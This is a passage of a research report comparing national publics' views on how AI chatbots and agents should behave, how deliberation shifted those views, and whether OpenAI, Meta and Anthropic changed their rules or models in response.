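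Support for these features differed between the countries. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that 82.8 percent of Nigerians but only 58.1 percent of South Africans wanted agents to remember past behavior and preferences by default. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 25 points in samples of this size. Support for letting users select and update what an agent remembers was 90.9 percent in Nigeria and also high in South Africa. In both countries, more than 80 percent supported telling users about personalized answers and the use of their data. Nigerians were also much more supportive of agents that respond to emotional cues, with 88.5 percent in favor if the user knows. A worldwide survey that reports a single figure for sub-Saharan Africa would hide these differences.

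The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants favored humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues, but Indians were more cautious about humanlike interaction and relationships than about personalization, according to Serban. Gender made no consistent difference across the five countries, but Hernandez Marquez found in *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* that Turkish men were consistently more supportive than Turkish women of proposals on personalization and on agents that prompt users.

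All five publics preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones, as Indians and Americans did at the 2025 industry-wide forum. The Indians and Americans wanted agents to ask about culture rather than guess it, so a company that gave everyone in India the same "Indian" agent would go against their preference. A single worldwide rule that agents ask first could satisfy both publics, and agents following it could still behave differently with a Tamil Christian than with a Punjabi Sikh.

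The 2025 forum also found support for using agents on repetitive or low-risk tasks and caution about using them on complex medical and financial ones. Participants were more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's summary gives no percentages and compares the two countries only on cultural tailoring, so it is unclear whether Indians and Americans were equally cautious about letting an agent move money.

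### When the same design has different effects

A rule that two publics both want may still affect them differently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this for humanlike design, which majorities in all four countries had accepted in 2023 if users knew about it.

In the first experiment, people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, knowing that it was a chatbot. Afterward, 78 percent still rated it as at least somewhat empathetic and 75 percent as at least somewhat conscious. When people explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent how well it understood their perspective, and 23 percent its response speed, while hardly anyone mentioned consciousness.

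The researchers used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot for their second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries. One set of changes gave it a name, a human emoji, informal language and a varying response speed. The other made it warmer and had it ask social follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, the first set made it seem 0.20 points more humanlike on average and the second 0.18. Together they added 0.39, so neither appears to have strengthened or weakened the other's effect.

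The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a game played for real money, and used the chat logs to assess engagement. The humanlike versions often increased engagement, but designs that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. A worldwide limit on humanlike design may therefore not protect everyone equally.

The evidence for differences between particular countries is weaker because each version had only about 100 users per country. If ratings varied as much as in the first experiment, the estimated effect of a version on how humanlike it seemed would have a margin of error of about 0.35 points in any one country, almost as large as the average effect of the most humanlike version. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of ordinary size in a country with no significant result.

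### Do people agree only when it costs them nothing?

A skeptic could argue that people in many countries support disclosure and consent because they don't have to give anything up for them. A notice takes a second to read, and someone who dislikes personalization can refuse permission. On this view, countries would disagree once a question involved a real sacrifice.

In the 2023 results, the gap between the highest and lowest country averaged 12 points on the 13 proposals that mentioned whether someone knew about a practice or had agreed to it, and 13 points on the other 21. If the skeptic is right, countries should have been closer together on the first group, so this rough test gives that view little support.

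Informing users or asking their permission raised support within each country but did little to narrow the gaps between countries. With permission, the gap on online activity fell from 33 points to 25. When users knew about the practice, the gap on past conversations fell from 13 points to 10, while the gap on humanlike design rose from 9 to 12.

A quarter of the Germans opposed personalization based on online activity even with the user's permission. This is especially hard for the skeptic to explain, because anyone who objected to personalization could have supported the version with permission and then refused permission. The opponents may have doubted that companies would respect a refusal, or worried about people who click "accept" without reading.

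National publics also agreed on proposals that take something away from users. At least 73 percent in every country supported limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, which would remove a feature some users want. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most supporters would probably give up nothing themselves. Reminders that a chatbot is a bot are a better test, since they would interrupt everyone. People in each country split roughly in half on the reminders, with no large gap between countries.

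The subject of a proposal mattered more than whether it mentioned knowledge or consent.

| Subject | Proposals | Average gap between highest and lowest country, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, edgy or offensive answers | 7 | 7 |
| Romance with chatbots and help with human relationships | 5 | 10 |
| Seeming human | 2 | 10 |
| Past conversations | 3 | 11 |
| Questions outside the chatbot's intended use | 2 | 13 |
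| Emotional cues and conversational tactics | 2 | 15 |
| Sources and perspectives | 10 | 16 |
| Online activity | 3 | 22 |

The four publics differed barely more than chance would produce on predictable answers and on offensive answers. They differed much more on which institutions a chatbot should rely on and what it may learn from people's activity elsewhere. Some of these groups of proposals contain only two or three, and four countries are too few to establish a general pattern, but a future forum could test whether there is one.

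The skeptic has a stronger case about how strongly people want disclosure and consent. Someone rating proposals one at a time can support all of them. In a *choice experiment*, people have to pick between options that each lack something, which shows what they value more. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States. It covered 11 ethical principles and AI systems for medicine, finance and education.

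Suppose one medical app protects privacy and another explains its decisions. The standard model for analyzing such choices is

probability of choosing A = e^(value of A) / (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))

If privacy is worth 1.0 to a group of people and transparency 0.6, about 60 percent of them will choose the private app. If neither principle matters to them, both values are zero and about half will choose each app. Researchers can estimate these values from many such choices.

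Overall, participants most favored privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency. Disclosure counts as a form of transparency, so it did well when people had to choose between principles. Consent falls under a separate principle, freedom and autonomy, which was not among the top three, although people who care about privacy may well want consent too. Preferences also varied considerably between countries and between uses of AI, so publics that agree on a list of principles may still rank them differently.

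Carroll and colleagues sorted participants by their patterns of choice, and the largest group, 47 percent, differed from the overall pattern by showing no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and think its members leave the matter to regulators. Many people who approve of disclosure in a survey might therefore give up little to get it.

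An agent that stops to ask permission takes longer to finish a task. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants in the 2025 industry-wide forum were more open to high-risk uses if agents asked for permission. But they were discussing such agents rather than using them, and people who have to approve many payments a month may feel differently.

At the 2025 forum on AI glasses and other wearables, Meta asked who should decide the rules for the technology. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Indians and Americans both strongly supported letting users control when the devices record and process their surroundings. But user control does not protect bystanders, and the two publics differed on who should decide the rules in shared spaces. For public places, Americans preferred to leave the decision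 to individuals, while Indians slightly preferred government rules. Americans wanted schools and workplaces to have the main say on their own premises, but Indians saw a significant role for government there too.

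## Whether discussion narrowed the differences between countries

Some of the agreement between Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States at the end of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots existed before the discussions began. Researchers therefore have to compare the differences between countries before and after discussion to find out whether it brought the four publics closer.

Countries *converge* when the spread of their average views shrinks. People often use the word for two other changes, which can happen without the spread shrinking. The table shows all three changes with invented ratings from 0 to 10 for three people in each of two countries. The ratings start at 1, 3 and 5 in Country A and at 4, 6 and 8 in Country B, so the averages start 3 points apart.

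| Change | Country A ends at | Country B ends at | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People within each country draw closer to one another | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | Stays at 3 |
| Both countries move in the same direction | 2, 4, 6 | 6, 8, 10 | Rises to 4 |
| Convergence between countries | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 7 | Falls to 1 |

When people within each country come to agree, the two publics can become more distinct. At the start, one person in Country A gives a higher rating than one person in Country B, but in the first row, everyone in Country B ends up giving a higher rating than everyone in Country A.

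### Measuring the spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the country averages:

spread = √( [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₖ − m)²] / k )

Here x₁ to xₖ are the averages of the k countries, and m is the average of those averages. The table applies the formula to three questions from the 2023 forum, using the average ratings that Chang and colleagues published.

| Proposal | | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Spread |
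|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | Before | 4.63 | 3.77 | 4.11 | 4.40 | 0.32 |
| | After | 4.70 | 4.31 | 4.41 | 4.55 | 0.15 |
| Let users do anything lawful, informed or not | Before | 6.80 | 5.92 | 5.56 | 5.35 | 0.55 |
| | After | 6.63 | 5.36 | 5.66 | 5.02 | 0.60 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | Before | 5.64 | 5.20 | 4.80 | 5.09 | 0.30 |
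| | After | 5.59 | 4.77 | 5.57 | 4.91 | 0.37 |

The spread between countries fell by more than half on romance but rose slightly on lawful use. The rise was mainly because support fell in Germany and the United States but hardly changed in Brazil, which was already the most permissive.

On humanlike design, the distance between the highest and lowest country barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.82 points. But Spain moved from the bottom to just below Brazil, while Germany and the United States slipped, so four fairly evenly spaced countries became two pairs. The standard deviation reflects this change in spacing, which the highest-to-lowest distance does not show.

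Discussion may not explain why the spread between countries on romance fell among participants, even though the control group's spread rose from 0.21 to 0.27 over the same weeks. Much of the participants' initial spread came from Germany, where they started 1.1 points below the control group and then moved about halfway toward it. The German volunteers may have been unusually strict at first. Without Germany, the spread among the other three countries still fell from 0.21 to 0.12, but these differences are tiny. If individual ratings vary by about three points around their average, random samples of this size would typically show a spread of about 0.13 even if the four publics held identical views.

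### All the questions together

Countries' answers to a single question can converge by chance, so it is better to look at all the questions. Chang and colleagues report before-and-after averages for participants and the control group on 35 questions answered on a 0-to-10 scale.

| | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the spread fell | 22 | 16 |
| Questions on which the spread rose | 13 | 19 |
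| Average spread before | 0.435 | 0.348 |
| Average spread after | 0.382 | 0.360 |

The general question on humanlike design is missing from the control group's results. Adding it for participants would make the count 22 out of 36.

On average, the views of participants in the four countries moved slightly closer together, while those of the control group did not, but the evidence is weak. The differences between countries shrank on 22 of the 35 questions. If they were equally likely to grow or shrink on each question, they would shrink on 22 or more about one time in eleven. Many of the questions are also closely related, which makes a lopsided count more likely by chance.

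The effect is also small, a fall of less than 0.07 points on an 11-point scale after subtracting the control group's change. Participants from different countries started further apart than the control group and were still slightly further apart after a weekend of deliberation. A company that had surveyed only the control group, which had no discussion, would have found the countries' publics at least as similar.

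The strongest evidence of real convergence comes from a proposal that chatbots draw perspectives from international organizations, even where these conflict with local or national views. Ratings fell by 0.7 points in Brazil and 0.4 in Germany, where they had been highest, and rose by 0.3 in Spain, where they had been lowest. The spread between countries dropped from 0.60 to 0.26, while in the control group, which did not take part, it went only from 0.42 to 0.41. The fall in Brazil and the rise in Spain were both significant after subtracting the control group's changes.

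Participants' views also moved closer together across countries on whether people may use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person. The spread between countries fell from 0.65 to 0.42 among participants and rose from 0.60 to 0.77 in the control group. Most of this came from Brazil, where participants became less tolerant of the practice and the control group became slightly more tolerant.

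The widest disagreement, over using people's online activity to personalize answers, hardly changed. Brazil started 3.0 points above Germany and finished 2.8 points above it, while the spread fell from 1.07 to 1.04. These results give developers little reason to expect that discussion will resolve a large national difference.

The countries moved further apart on some questions. The spread between countries nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.40, on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role. Support rose by 0.9 points in Spain and 0.6 in the United States but did not change in Germany. The spread on this question fell in the control group.

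### Moving together without moving closer

After discussion, participants in all four countries turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Average ratings fell by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.9 in Germany, 0.7 in Spain and 1.0 in the United States, which were among the largest changes in the forum. But the spread between the countries' average ratings was 0.41 before discussion and 0.42 after, so their differences did not narrow.

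On 13 of the 35 questions, all four countries' averages moved in the same direction. The spread between them rose on seven of those questions and fell on six, so movement in the same direction was almost no guide to whether the countries moved closer together.

The 2024 forum on AI agents provides a clearer example. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combined three questions about whether AI has a positive impact on everyday life, work and personal life. The table gives the share of participants who thought it did.

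| Country | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | 11.5 |
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | 11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | 8.4 |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% | 11.8 |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | 1.1 |

Every country became more positive, but South Africa, already the least positive, hardly changed. The gap between the most and least positive countries grew from 14.5 to 24.9 points, and the standard deviation from 5.3 to 9.1. South Africa accounts for nearly all of the increase. Among the other four countries, the standard deviation rose only from 2.2 to 2.4.

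In 2023 the same measure rose in all four countries, but the gap between Brazil, the most positive, and the United States, the least positive, barely narrowed, from 27.8 to 27.3 points.

These figures measure people's attitude to AI in general, not their views on how it should behave. A South African who is unsure whether AI has improved her life may still want the same rules for it as a Nigerian who is sure that it has. But the figures show that countries can move apart even when people in every country become more positive about AI.

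### Why gaps might narrow

Participants in each country read the same arguments for and against the same proposals, which could bring the countries' averages together by introducing people to considerations they had missed. For example, if Spaniards had rarely considered what international organizations might add, and Brazilians had rarely considered the drawbacks of ignoring local views, a briefing that covered both would move them in opposite directions. A slanted briefing could also bring the averages together by pulling everyone toward its writers' opinion. Giving half the participants in each country a different but equally balanced briefing would help to separate these explanations. If the two halves ended up with different average opinions, the choice of briefing would be responsible.

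People given the same briefing can still come away with different levels of knowledge. Before the 2023 forum, 39.5 percent of Germans and 25.3 percent of Brazilians could correctly say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or present false information as true. Afterward, the figures were 60.0 and 32.7 percent. Both groups improved, but the gap between them almost doubled, from 14.2 to 27.3 percentage points.

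Some of the change in averages may come from people who had no opinion at first. On romance for informed users, the share of Germans who answered "don't know" fell from 13.3 to 4.6 percent, and support rose from 25.7 to 37.2 percent. Opposition stayed at about 50 percent. Much of the new support could therefore have come from people who had been undecided rather than from opponents who changed their minds.

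The averages presumably leave out people who answer "don't know," so they can change when those people start giving ratings. If the newly decided Germans gave romance an average rating of 7, they would have raised the German average from 3.77 to about 4.06, accounting for roughly half of the actual increase. They would have needed an average rating of nearly 10 to explain all of it, so other people must have changed their answers too. A fall in "don't know" answers also does not always narrow the gaps between countries. On the question about entertaining chatbots, these answers fell in all four countries, but the spread nearly doubled.

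Group pressure within separate national forums is a poor explanation for convergence between countries. People may move toward the middle of their group because they dislike standing out. But if both ends of a German group do this, the German average stays the same, and so does its distance from the Brazilian average. If the minority gives way to the majority instead, each country's average moves further in the direction it already leaned, which would widen the gap between a mostly favorable country and a mostly opposed one.

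Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change within groups in an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Where possible, each group had at least one supporter and one opponent.

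For seven minutes before the group discussion, some participants watched an unrelated video, and others wrote down their view, what they knew about the policy and how an opponent might reason. The rest discussed the same topics with an AI chatbot that the researchers had instructed to ask questions and stay neutral. Participants rated the policy on a seven-point scale just before and just after the group discussion.

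| Preparation | Groups | Fall in the distance between a group's most extreme opinions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 131 | 0.37 |
| Written reflection | 132 | 0.45 |
| Conversation with the chatbot | 128 | 0.56 |

Groups of strangers with opposing views drew closer after a short text chat, but every group had a discussion, so the experiment cannot show how much opinions would have converged without one. The chatbot's advantage over the video is also uncertain, because a difference of 0.19 points between two sets of about 130 groups could easily be due to chance.

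The chatbot affected when people changed their minds more than how much. About 30 percent of those who talked to it changed their rating before the discussion began, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion. By the end, the average person had moved by about three-quarters of a point in all three conditions. In a forum across countries, a first survey taken after people have read the briefing will therefore miss part of the change.

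The participants in Li and colleagues' study were all Americans, so it could not test for convergence between countries. Within a country, some differences between groups can shrink while others grow. Before the 2023 forum, Spanish men were about 19 points more likely than Spanish women to support letting informed users do as they like with AI, including romance. The gap fell to 12 points as women moved toward the men's position. On the same question, Spaniards under 25 became less supportive and older Spaniards became more supportive, which opened a significant gap between the age groups.

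### When people from different countries meet

In Meta's forums on chatbots and agents, each country deliberated separately, so discussion across borders cannot explain any narrowing of the differences between countries. Brazilians and Spaniards, for example, moved closer on international organizations without hearing one another's reasons.

Two earlier European events did bring people together. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2009) describe Tomorrow's Europe, held in October 2007, as the first transnational deliberative poll. A random sample of 362 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union spent a weekend at the European Parliament in Brussels discussing social, economic and foreign policy.

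In *A visit to the Europe-wide public sphere*, Fishkin wrote that the event "brought old and new Europe into the same room," both physically and in their views. People from the newer member states became more willing to admit a Muslim country to the EU. But unlike people from the older member states, most of them thought the EU was admitting too many countries too fast, so the two sides still disagreed about enlargement as a whole.

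Europolis followed in 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections. It again drew a random sample from all 27 countries and asked participants about climate change, immigration and how they intended to vote (Isernia and Fishkin, 2014, *The EuroPolis deliberative poll*). The participants met for three days in Brussels and spoke to one another through interpreters. The organizers wanted to know whether Europeans could hold a common political discussion. *Europolis and the European public sphere* (Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, 2014) places the poll within a long dispute between scholars who thought such a discussion already existed and those who thought it was unattainable.

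According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, participants became better informed, more open to other people's views, and more tolerant of immigration. They also identified more strongly as Europeans and were more willing to accept climate policies that would require large short-term sacrifices.

These changes describe Europeans as a whole. Countries could have moved closer together, moved apart or stayed as far apart as before, and the samples were too small to show which happened. Tomorrow's Europe had 362 participants from 27 countries, or about 13 per country, which gives a margin of error of 27 percentage points for each country. Europolis was about the same size. Comparing older and newer member states is more realistic. If a quarter of the 362 came from newer members, the margin of error for the gap between the two groups would be about 12 points, small enough to detect a large change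 but not a modest one.

Europolis shows that ordinary people can discuss a contested subject across language barriers, which answers one practical objection to bringing people from different countries together in a forum on AI. Its effect on identity may be harder to reproduce. The participants were about to elect the same parliament, and a weekend together could plausibly remind them that they belonged to one political community. Brazilians and Germans who use the same chatbot have much less in common politically.

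An organizer could test whether talking with people from another country narrows the differences. Volunteers in two countries would be randomly assigned, half to national groups and half to mixed groups with interpreters, and everyone would get the same briefing. If the gap between the countries ended up smaller in the mixed groups, conversation across borders would be the likely cause. With 200 people from each country in each kind of group, the margin of error for that comparison would be about 0.8 points on the 0-to-10 scale, so it would make sense to choose a question on which the countries start far apart, such as the use of online activity in Brazil and Germany.

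## Whether the results change how AI systems behave

Agreement between national publics affects users only if a developer acts on it. The developer has to turn the agreement into a written rule, train a model on that rule or change a product setting, and then test whether the model's behavior changed. Unless the developer also publishes what it did, outsiders cannot tell whether the deliberation made any difference.

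The table shows how far each exercise had visibly gone by early December 2026. Companies may have done more in private.

| Exercise | Last step with public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | A trained model, tested against another | Use of the full set of public principles in a product |
| OpenAI's ranking study, 2025 | Edits to the Model Spec | A test of whether the edits changed the model's answers |
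| Meta's forums, 2022–2025 | Findings | A rule or product setting traced to a finding |
| CIP's Global Dialogues | Findings passed to companies and to Stanford's 2025 forum | A rule or product setting traced to a finding |
| UNESCO's consultation, 2020 | A recommendation to governments | Evidence of an effect on AI systems |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | A summary of views | An agreed rule |

### What OpenAI changed, declined and deferred

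After about 1,000 people ranked its models' answers, OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into clarifications of what the Model Spec already intended and changes of principle. It warned that public input was less likely to change rules with higher levels of authority. Its reviewers also weighed each proposal against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that participants could not see, such as mass political manipulation.

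OpenAI announced the results on August 27, 2025, and revised the Model Spec 16 days later. In its *Model Release Notes*, it credited the study with "several other improvements" in the revision, which also added rules for AI agents that did not come from the study. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already informed some changes by February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

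The best-documented edit concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Under the old wording, a model might have refused to write a speech for a named candidate because the request was not "general."

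The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording and gives a speech for "Candidate X" as an example of a request to accept. The model must still refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Public input therefore affected a root rule, which has the highest level of authority, but only clarified an existing policy.

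Two other passages in that version match themes from the study. One tells the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, such as when someone who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The other approves of criticizing "conversion therapy" as lacking scientific validity. OpenAI's release notes do not list which edits came from the public, so either passage could have another source.

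OpenAI did not adopt two changes that many participants wanted. It declined to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, according to both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more research and product work. A year later, the adult mode it had been exploring still had no release date.

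OpenAI therefore clarified its wording where it already agreed with the public, but did not adopt the public's preferences where it saw a danger. That can be reasonable, because tailored political messages can harm people other than the user who asks for them. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. This seems harder to justify, because showing each participant the old and new wording would have taken only a few minutes.

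### Whether the edits have lasted

OpenAI reorganized the whole Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Its release note, reposted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on memory, personalization and oversight but no change to the rule on political content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, though many passages were moved or reworded. The new version probably keeps the substance of the edit on political persuasion, but neither account confirms that the sentence is still there.

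The 2026 revision also weakened a rule on an issue that participants in several exercises cared about. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that agents should minimize and disclose irreversible actions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has now moved that principle from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly switch it off. Nothing in the release note suggests that OpenAI asked the public about this change.

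That principle also shows why influence shouldn't be inferred from agreement. Participants in the industry-wide forum wanted something similar, that agents get approval before the final step of a risky task. But OpenAI published the principle two months before the forum, so the forum cannot have caused it.

Even an edit that survives may not change the models people use. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of its Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. To track the gap, OpenAI has released a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models score higher, which OpenAI attributes mostly to real improvement and in small part to judging older models by rules written after their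 release. *SpecEval* (2025), a check from outside the company, uses AI models to judge whether other models follow their developers' published rules.

Such tests show whether a model follows the document, but not whether the public's edits made a difference. Because newer models tend to follow all the rules better, a researcher would have to subtract the general improvement:

effect of an edit = change in compliance with the edited rule − change in compliance with similar rules left alone

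Suppose an older model follows the edited rule on political content in 70 percent of test conversations and a newer one in 85 percent. If compliance with comparable unedited rules rose from 72 to 82 percent, the edit would account for about 5 points of the 15-point increase. The test would have to give both models the same requests and judge their responses by the new wording. OpenAI could run this test more easily than anyone else, because it has the old models and knows which sentences the public changed.

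### Meta and friendly companionship

Meta has been less specific. It has said that its forums inform its work on AI, but it does not appear to have published a list linking findings to specific rules or features. Its broad conclusion from the 2024 forum, in favor of personalized AI, would fit almost any plan for a more personalized product. Past participants may have learned more from the follow-up calls that Stanford announced.

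Romance with chatbots is one topic on which the results can be compared with a company's rules. In October 2023, about three-quarters of participants in each of four countries wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

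Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged enforcement had been inconsistent. Reuters reported that the rules still allowed romantic roleplay with adults.

Later that August, Meta also said it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use and train its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

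This is strong evidence that the forum's finding did not govern Meta's rules. The forum had not asked about children, so Meta did not contradict a direct answer about them. But people who opposed romance even for adults would hardly have approved of it for a 14-year-old. The finding had been available to Meta for well over a year when a reporter's questions led the company to remove the passage within weeks.

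The case does not prove that anyone at Meta read the finding and rejected it, because in a large company the team that runs a public forum may have little contact with the people who write training instructions. That lack of contact would also be a failure. A company could prevent it by requiring whoever writes a chatbot rule to record any relevant public finding and, if the rule departs from it, explain why.

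Meta could have used the same forum's results to defend its choice as it applied to adults. More than a third of participants would have allowed romance for informed users, and a company might reasonably protect the freedom of a large minority. But Meta does not appear to have made this argument publicly.

### A constitution written by the public

The most complete example of turning public answers into a working model dates from 2023. Anthropic and CIP asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the country on age, gender, income and region, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 short statements on a website called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements.

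The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups that tended to vote differently, and rewrote them as instructions that a model could use in training. A statement that AI should not be racist, for example, would become an instruction to choose the less racist of two answers. About half of the ideas in the resulting "public constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

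Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its answers using written principles, then learns from an AI's judgments about which answers follow those principles better.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and race. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse.

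The experiment shows that principles written by the public can change a model without making it less capable. But it cannot show how much any single principle contributed to the difference, since the two constitutions differed in many ways. Choices by Anthropic's researchers also affected the result, such as how to merge similar statements and word the final instructions.

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic has since replaced that constitution with a much longer document, in which the influence of one principle is hard to trace.

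Nobody appears to have repeated the whole process with publics in several countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Developers can train on such ratings, but the participants did not write or agree on any rules. OpenAI's 2025 study covered 19 countries and led to changes in a written rule, but it did not compare a model trained with those changes to one trained without them.

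A transnational version would have to handle disagreements that Anthropic could mostly avoid by keeping only widely supported statements. A developer could train one model on principles from Brazil, another on principles from Germany and a third on principles that both publics accept, then have new participants in both countries compare the models without knowing which was which. If Germans liked the shared model almost as much as the German one, they would lose little from a single worldwide default.

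### Findings as tests

Public views can also affect AI without entering a developer's rules. CIP runs Weval, an open website where people write tests for AI models. Each test contains a set of requests and a list of what a good answer should and should not contain. The website sends the requests to many models, and other AI models grade the replies.

CIP's Global Dialogues found that people want agents to ask before taking high-stakes actions. To test whether a model does this, someone could tell it to pay a $2,000 invoice from an unfamiliar supplier and check whether it asks for confirmation first. Anyone could run the test on models from several companies without the companies' permission, and publish the results. A company would find it harder to ignore a poor score next to a competitor's good one than a percentage in a survey report.

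The AI models that assign the grades can misjudge an answer, particularly in languages they handle badly. Volunteers write the tests, so a test represents the public only if its criteria come from a representative exercise and its author has translated them faithfully.

Developers could also use *DeliberationBench*, in which Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with Stanford's deliberative polls, to test a model before release. They could then investigate a model that moved opinions in the opposite direction from the polls. But a good score would not rule out manipulation, because the test measures where opinions end up, not how the model moved them. The test also relies on American polls, so it does not yet provide a standard for a chatbot used in Nigeria or Turkey.

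### What would bind a developer

To be worth having, a commitment must at least require a company to answer every public recommendation and give its reasons. OpenAI did much of this in August 2025, but voluntarily and after seeing the results. A promise made beforehand would stop a company from staying silent about findings it disliked.

An outside audit would test whether the company had done what it claimed. The auditor would need access to the relevant versions of the model and the right to publish without the company's approval. The rule being audited would also need to be precise, since nobody can audit a promise to "take public views into account." Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish specs for how their models should behave, but that little independent guidance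 exists on how to write them.

Only law can force a company to follow a rule it does not want. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. The EU's AI Act has a similar disclosure rule. Both rules fit what participants in the 2023 forum wanted, but neither law requires developers to consult the public or follow its views, and neither bans romantic chatbots for adults.

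The law could also help enforce a company's own promises. Consumer-protection agencies can act against firms that deceive their customers, and quietly breaking a specific public commitment might count as deception. The Model Spec would be hard to enforce this way because OpenAI openly says that its models do not yet fully follow it.

The companies' existing promises are modest.

| Company | What it has promised | What it does not appear to have promised |
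|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To be open about the important rules for its own consumer products and the reasons for them | To answer or adopt the results of future public exercises |
| Anthropic | To take the public's views into account, as one of CIP's "committed audiences" | To retrain Claude on principles that the public writes |
| Meta | To use its forums to inform its work on AI | To explain publicly which findings it accepted or rejected |

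OpenAI was also among CIP's committed audiences. Its Model Spec goes further in principle, stating that humanity should be in control of "how AI behaviors are shaped," but it does not give the public a procedure for exercising that control.
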